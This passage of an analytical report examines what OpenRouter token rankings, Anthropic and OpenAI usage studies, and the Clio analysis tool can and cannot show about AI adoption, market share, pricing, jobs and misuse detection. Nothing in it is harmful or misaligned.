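OpenRouter doesn't separate work from personal use, and its programming share is a poor measure of work use. Anthropic classified only 64% of software development requests on Claude.ai as work. On its API, where companies build products, 74% of all records were for work, a much larger share than for the same models on Claude.ai overall.

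### Geography

Most of the regional figures measure different things. OpenRouter reports shares of spending by billing address. Anthropic and OpenAI both adjust for population, but Anthropic publishes an index and OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person.

Data from OpenRouter and Claude.ai both point to heavy use in Asia, but they don't support a closer comparison. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, Asia's share of spending on OpenRouter rose from about 13% to 31% in the year to November 2025. North America's share was below half for most of that period, and Europe's ranged from the mid-teens to the low twenties. The leading countries by total use of Claude.ai in November 2025 were the United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

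OpenRouter's own figures on language and region seem to conflict. English accounts for 83% of tokens and simplified Chinese for 5%, although accounts in Asia pay for almost a third of use. Both can be true, because many developers in India and Singapore write in English, and an app for Thai customers may add pages of English instructions to each short Thai question.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings seem to differ on whether poorer countries are catching up in AI use. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person tends to have 0.7% higher Claude use per person. The share of population-adjusted use from the 20 countries with the highest use per person had risen from 45% to 48% by February 2026. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT grew faster in lower-income countries up to July 2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that its user base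 has since become more global.

These findings don't directly contradict each other, because they cover different periods and use different measures. Fast growth from a low base can also still leave a wide gap. But the products may really be spreading differently. ChatGPT had reached about 10% of the world's adults by July 2025, while Claude's users in countries with little adoption are still mostly technical early adopters. We can't tell from the figures how much of the difference is due to price, language or availability.

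### Market share

The 2026 rankings have drawn attention mainly for the success of Chinese models. Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, reported in *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) that OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ended 22 November 2026. Six of the top nine models were Chinese, with 111.16 trillion tokens between them, and the other three were American, with 19.21 trillion.

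Chinese models lead by almost six to one among the top nine, but those nine account for only 130.37 trillion tokens. The report doesn't give the nationality of the models that account for the other 79.63 trillion, or 38% of the total. Chinese models therefore had at least 53% of all tokens and American models at least 9%. If every remaining token went to American models, which is very unlikely, their share would be 47%, so the top-nine count leaves the size of the Chinese lead uncertain. The count also puts a developer at a disadvantage if its customers are spread over many versions of its models, since every version may fall outside the top nine.

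Chinese models processed most of the platform's tokens, but that majority depends heavily on one model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 processed 65 trillion tokens, or 31% of the platform's total. Without it, the Chinese models in the top nine would have had about 32% of the remaining tokens.

Weekly changes in the top nine can also mislead. Yicai Global reports that the combined total for Chinese models in the top nine fell 6.7% in a week, even though the leading Chinese model grew 16%. Tokens outside the top nine rose from about 60 trillion to 80 trillion that week, calculated from the published growth rates. One likely reason is that a Chinese model dropped out of the top nine, so its tokens no longer counted toward the Chinese total even though people were still using it.

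The phrase "call volume" is also confusing, because a call is normally one request to a model, but Yicai Global's figures are in tokens. In the invented example, the coding agents made about twice as many calls as the chat users but used 89 times as many tokens. A model can therefore lead in tokens without handling the most calls or having the most users.

Headlines about "global AI usage" overstate the same data, which cover only OpenRouter's traffic. Yicai Global warns against equating the figures with global market share. In the 2025 study, Chinese open-weight models averaged only 13% of weekly tokens, but this doesn't contradict the ranking, since the two describe the platform a year apart.

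The Chinese models' lead might shrink or disappear if usage were measured by spending. Those in the top nine processed 5.8 times as many tokens as the American ones, so the two groups would have earned the same if the American models cost 5.8 times as much per token. That difference is plausible for some pairs of models. In the 2025 study, customers paid an average of $1.94 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, about five times the $0.39 they paid for a version of DeepSeek V3. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost only $0.15. The November 2026 report gives no prices, but it says Chinese developers have trouble turning their lead in traffic into revenue.

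Aubakirova and colleagues also report that Claude took more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period they studied. In the chart's caption, however, they call it a share of requests, so even this figure may not measure spending.

Web visits and user counts measure other kinds of market share. DeepSeek's 65 trillion tokens on OpenRouter add nothing to its share of web visits in Similarweb's estimates. User totals, such as ChatGPT's 700 million a week in July 2025, can't be converted directly into tokens, because token use depends on how people use AI. If all 700 million behaved like the chat users in the invented example, they would use about 25 trillion tokens a week, about an eighth of OpenRouter's weekly total of 210 trillion in late November 2026. About 7.5 million people who worked like the example's programmers would use the full 210 trillion.

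## What can forecasters and policymakers infer from usage data?

OpenRouter's totals attract forecasters because they come out weekly and rise quickly. Yicai Global puts the platform's weekly volume at 7.18 trillion tokens in late November 2025 and 210 trillion a year later. That is about 29 times as much, or a doubling roughly every 11 weeks. AI use as a whole may have grown at a very different rate, because traffic on one router can rise for reasons other than growth in overall use.

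### Why OpenRouter grew

Part of the growth comes from more customers. Aubakirova and colleagues reported that the platform had more than 5 million developers in late 2025, and OpenRouter's home page advertised more than 10 million users in September 2026. If the two figures count the same thing, the number of customers doubled and the average customer used about 15 times as many tokens. But the home page's figures are rough. The page also mentions 4.2 million users, and its figure of "300T+" tokens a month was far below September's total, which was about 577 trillion based on the growth rate that EconoTimes reports.

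Agents account for much more of the growth in tokens. Keys that OpenRouter classifies as agentic produced about 600 trillion of the 790 trillion tokens in October 2026. If the platform handled about 30 trillion tokens in October 2025, when the agentic share was 8%, then agentic traffic grew about 250-fold, other traffic grew about sevenfold, and agentic keys accounted for nearly 80% of the increase. Some of this growth comes from longer requests. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average prompt had already grown about fourfold by late 2025. Agents also make more requests for each job, and we can't separate the two effects using token totals alone.

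Tokens have also become cheaper. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026. Spending rose 7.6-fold between those weeks, and each dollar bought almost six times as many tokens. The average price falls when a developer cuts its prices, when customers choose cheaper models, or when agents re-send text that providers bill at a discount. Part of the price drop may therefore be a result of agentic use rather than a cause of it.

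The hardest cause to measure is traffic that moves to OpenRouter from other channels. If a company switches its coding agents from OpenAI's API to OpenRouter, OpenRouter's token total rises while the world's total stays the same. To estimate this effect, a forecaster would need token totals from the large first-party APIs for the same months.

Spending is probably a better guide to demand than tokens. In the latest four-week comparison, paid tokens rose 39% while spending was flat, so a forecaster would expect rapid growth in demand if they extrapolated from tokens and none if they extrapolated from spending. Neither series measures the load on computers, since some models need much more hardware per token than others.

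### How one launch can move the totals

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a cheap coding model called Grok Code Fast 1 in late August 2025 and gave it away for a time. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, marked the year's major launches on a chart of OpenRouter's total tokens. Only this one coincided with an unusual rise. They also found that the share of open-weight models fell from 45% in August to 25% in December, which they attribute to xAI's popular closed models. Aubakirova and colleagues, who had OpenRouter's own records, describe steady growth to about a third over much the same period. The two teams may have treated free traffic differently.

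xAI's giveaway affects other results too. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of their chart of programming by developer because its model had been free, so the chart makes Claude's lead look larger than it was. Until late November 2025, programming was usually more than 80% of xAI's tokens. Roleplay and academic questions then suddenly increased, around the time some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free. Someone who saw only the category totals might have concluded that developers' interests had changed.

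A larger jump came in August 2026 with Ox Alpha, a free model from an anonymous developer. *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site DoNews, reports that the model processed 11.6 trillion tokens in its first three days. OpenRouter's weekly total rose by 18.1 trillion, or 24%. Without Ox Alpha's tokens the rise would have been about 9%, although some of its users would presumably have used another model instead. Because the developer was anonymous, it was also unclear whether Chinese models' share of the top 20's tokens had risen or fallen. Their share had been 68% the week before, and it was now 74% if Ox Alpha was Chinese and 59% if it was not.

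Free launches can badly distort a weekly figure, but they don't explain the growth over the year. Paid tokens rose 44-fold between January and November, faster than the platform's total, which rose about 33-fold.

### Does a lower price increase use?

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's use against its average price and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. They infer that customers respond little to price. But better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which hides the effect of price. The plot therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer cut the price of an existing model.

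Demirer and colleagues came closer to answering that question. Several companies may host the same open-weight model at different prices, so they compared each host's daily tokens with its price.

| What the comparison covers | Extra tokens with a 10% lower price |
|---|---|
| All models (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 0.5–0.7% |
| Open-weight models, with quality free to vary (Demirer and colleagues) | About 5.5% |
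| Hosts of the same open-weight model (Demirer and colleagues) | About 11% |

The last estimate is the most credible, but it is too high for the whole market, because a customer who moves from one host to another adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so not all of the response reflects customers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues conclude that falling prices are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run, but they leave open whether falling prices will raise it over several years, as companies find new uses for cheap models. Three of the paper's four authors work at least partly for Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

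From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenAI heavily discounted two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and left a third, Sol, at its list price, which created something like an experiment. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily tokens rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna but only 1.1-fold for Sol. Customers clearly respond to changes in a model's price. Most of the share that OpenAI gained came from other developers, which suggests that many customers switched, although shares would also shift if all the extra tokens were new use. Average daily use was even higher after the discounts ended, mostly because of a few very large users, as OpenRouter noted on X.

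OpenRouter also publishes a measure of how use responds to price. EconoTimes reports that the measure fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.2 in the fourth, where 1 means lower prices leave spending unchanged. It appears to compare total growth in tokens with the fall in the average price. If so, it counts any growth from new customers or better agents as a response to price, and it shouldn't be used to predict the effect of a price cut.

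### Do loyal early users signal a breakthrough?

Most models on OpenRouter lose 60 to 70% of their users in the first month, according to Tunguz (2025). Aubakirova and colleagues report higher retention in two groups, people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and people who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. About 40% of each group was still active in month five. They attribute this to each model being the first to solve some problem that these users had, after which switching was not worth the trouble. They suggest that such groups mark real advances in capability and may be the best predictor of a model's lasting success.

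Nobody has tested this as a forecast. The authors identified the loyal groups after the fact, from charts of a few leading models, and set no threshold in advance. There was also little time to compare groups, because the data ended in November. If June counts as month zero, the June group of Gemini 2.5 Pro users had reached month five by then, and no later group could have got that far.

Two of the study's examples also count against the idea. The most extreme case of early loyalty is GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI sold mainly on its low price. And Aubakirova and colleagues found no stable group of early users for DeepSeek's models, yet DeepSeek had the two most used models on OpenRouter in November 2026, so early loyalty would have been a poor guide to that success. It may still be useful. To test it fairly, forecasters could set a retention threshold now and check later whether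 the models that meet it keep their users or score better on independent benchmarks.

Retention after a discount needs the same caution. OpenRouter reports that nearly a third of the people who tried a discounted OpenAI model kept using it, which is close to Tunguz's figure for one-month retention of an ordinary model.

### Forecasts about jobs

Anthropic's data are more informative than OpenRouter's about effects on work. Anthropic's main measure is observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that already appear in Claude use. In April 2026, Anthropic launched the Economic Index Survey to compare this measure with workers' own views. The survey linked about 9,700 people's answers to a sample of up to 20 of each person's recent Claude sessions.

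Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, now and in 12 months. Their estimates for today were systematically higher than observed exposure, though respondents in occupations with higher observed exposure tended to give higher estimates. Nearly six in ten expected the share to be higher in a year, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

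Anthropic takes this as a sign that people use AI for more than its measure captures. That may be true, but survey respondents said what AI *could* do, while observed exposure measures what people have Claude do. A lawyer may believe AI could draft a contract unaided and still write every contract without it. The difference could also arise because few people do every task listed for their occupation.

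The estimates are hard to apply to the whole workforce because the sample has many programmers and no infrequent users, and only 12% of respondents were women. A forecaster could reweight the answers to match the workforce's mix of occupations, but that wouldn't fix the main problem, which is the lack of infrequent users. An accountant who uses Claude every week probably has a higher opinion of it than one who tried it once and gave up, and only the first would be in the sample.

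The results on job loss are less dramatic than those on capability. About 10% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year, slightly below the rate at which Americans lose jobs anyway. Of that 10%, 38% gave AI as a reason, which is only about 4% of all respondents. Respondents were more pessimistic about junior colleagues, and more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose their job above 60%. Both forecasts can be accurate only if the risk falls very heavily on junior staff.

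The survey also doesn't help much in predicting which occupations will change fastest, because software engineers and construction managers expected about the same increase in what AI can do, whatever their current exposure. Observed exposure is more useful for deciding where to look for effects, but employment and pay records are needed to find out whether those effects have happened. Anthropic could check the survey's predictions by asking the same people again in 2027.

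### Which data suit which decision?

Suppose a government is considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models and wants to know how many companies would be affected. Chinese models process most tokens on OpenRouter, but Fortune (2026) reports that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp, a corporate card and expense software company, use open-source or Chinese models. Both figures can be right, because a few heavy users can produce most of a platform's tokens. Ramp's figure may also be too low if it relies on payments, since a company can download a model for free or unknowingly use it inside another product.

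OpenRouter's data are better suited to estimating what restrictions would cost the people who use open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found that these models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. The data are a less reliable guide to how easily companies could switch models. OpenRouter's customers change models often, but when the same researchers examined firms on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, more than half used a single model in a given month. Most of the others relied on one model for more than 90% of their use. A business survey that asks about locally run models and models inside purchased software would answer the government's question more directly.

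Anthropic's and OpenAI's task data can help labor policymakers decide which occupations to watch. OpenRouter's categories are too broad for this, and its records don't show who the end users are.

The most useful evidence of misuse is in the conversations themselves. Anthropic has used Clio to find patterns across conversations. In September 2024, it found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to generate spam and manipulate search results. Anthropic removed the accounts, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also used Clio to watch for problems before the 2024 US election and during the launch of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Clio also showed that the company's other safety systems had missed some harmful requests for translation and had wrongly flagged job seekers' résumés because they contained personal information.

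Only authorized safety staff can trace a suspicious cluster to individual accounts, and when Anthropic announced Clio, its results did not automatically trigger penalties. This caution is justified because Clio's descriptions tend to exaggerate. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice" and that a cluster's label often describes its worst conversations. Claude will also find a problem in every conversation if asked to. Anthropic therefore advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is. A regulator could use them to learn what kinds of misuse exist, but not to set a target for reducing it.

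### Can outsiders check?

In most of these cases, outsiders have to rely on analyses that the companies chose to do. In spring 2026, Anthropic piloted an alternative in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude use (Anthropic, 2026). The groups were a Stanford lab that studies language technology, an Oxford lab that studies human cognition, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

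The researchers chose the questions, and Anthropic's staff helped phrase them so that Clio could answer them. After a trial on WildChat, the public collection of chats, Anthropic ran each study on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received only totals and descriptions of clusters. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules, but it had no right to block findings just because they were unwelcome.

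The groups reported these early results:

- Stanford found that more than half of conversations involved handing Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three quarters, the user set the direction.
- Oxford found that users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. This is a correlation, and a friendly user may equally well make Claude warmer.
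- METR's preliminary analysis suggests that newer models save programmers more time. It relies on Claude's guesses of how long each task would have taken without AI, which correlated with developers' actual times in an earlier study.

All three rely on Claude's judgment, and the researchers couldn't read the conversations to check it. This matters most for Oxford because, as Anthropic notes, the original accuracy tests of Clio covered only conversation topics, while Oxford studied users' emotions and Claude's behavior. Anthropic also withheld the results for one of Oxford's questions because the question's wording had probably produced misleading clusters.

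Privacy seems to have been better protected. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic has published the same aggregated data that the three groups received, so others can reanalyze them.

The pilot gave outsiders more freedom than published reports do, but Anthropic kept control of access. It chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis and had the final say on which data to share. It removed or edited clusters covering 3 to 4% of conversations in each study, mostly to hide methods of evading its safeguards. It also left out business plans and the API, where much of the economically important use takes place, so a regulator would have learned little from the pilot about how companies use Claude to replace staff.

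Anthropic is considering expanding the program, and suggests that other AI companies could apply the same privacy principles if they share usage data. That would remove privacy as a common reason for refusing access, but each company could still decide what outsiders may study and stop sharing data at any time. A policy that depends on these data needs a firmer commitment, such as an agreement to report the same measures for every product at fixed intervals.
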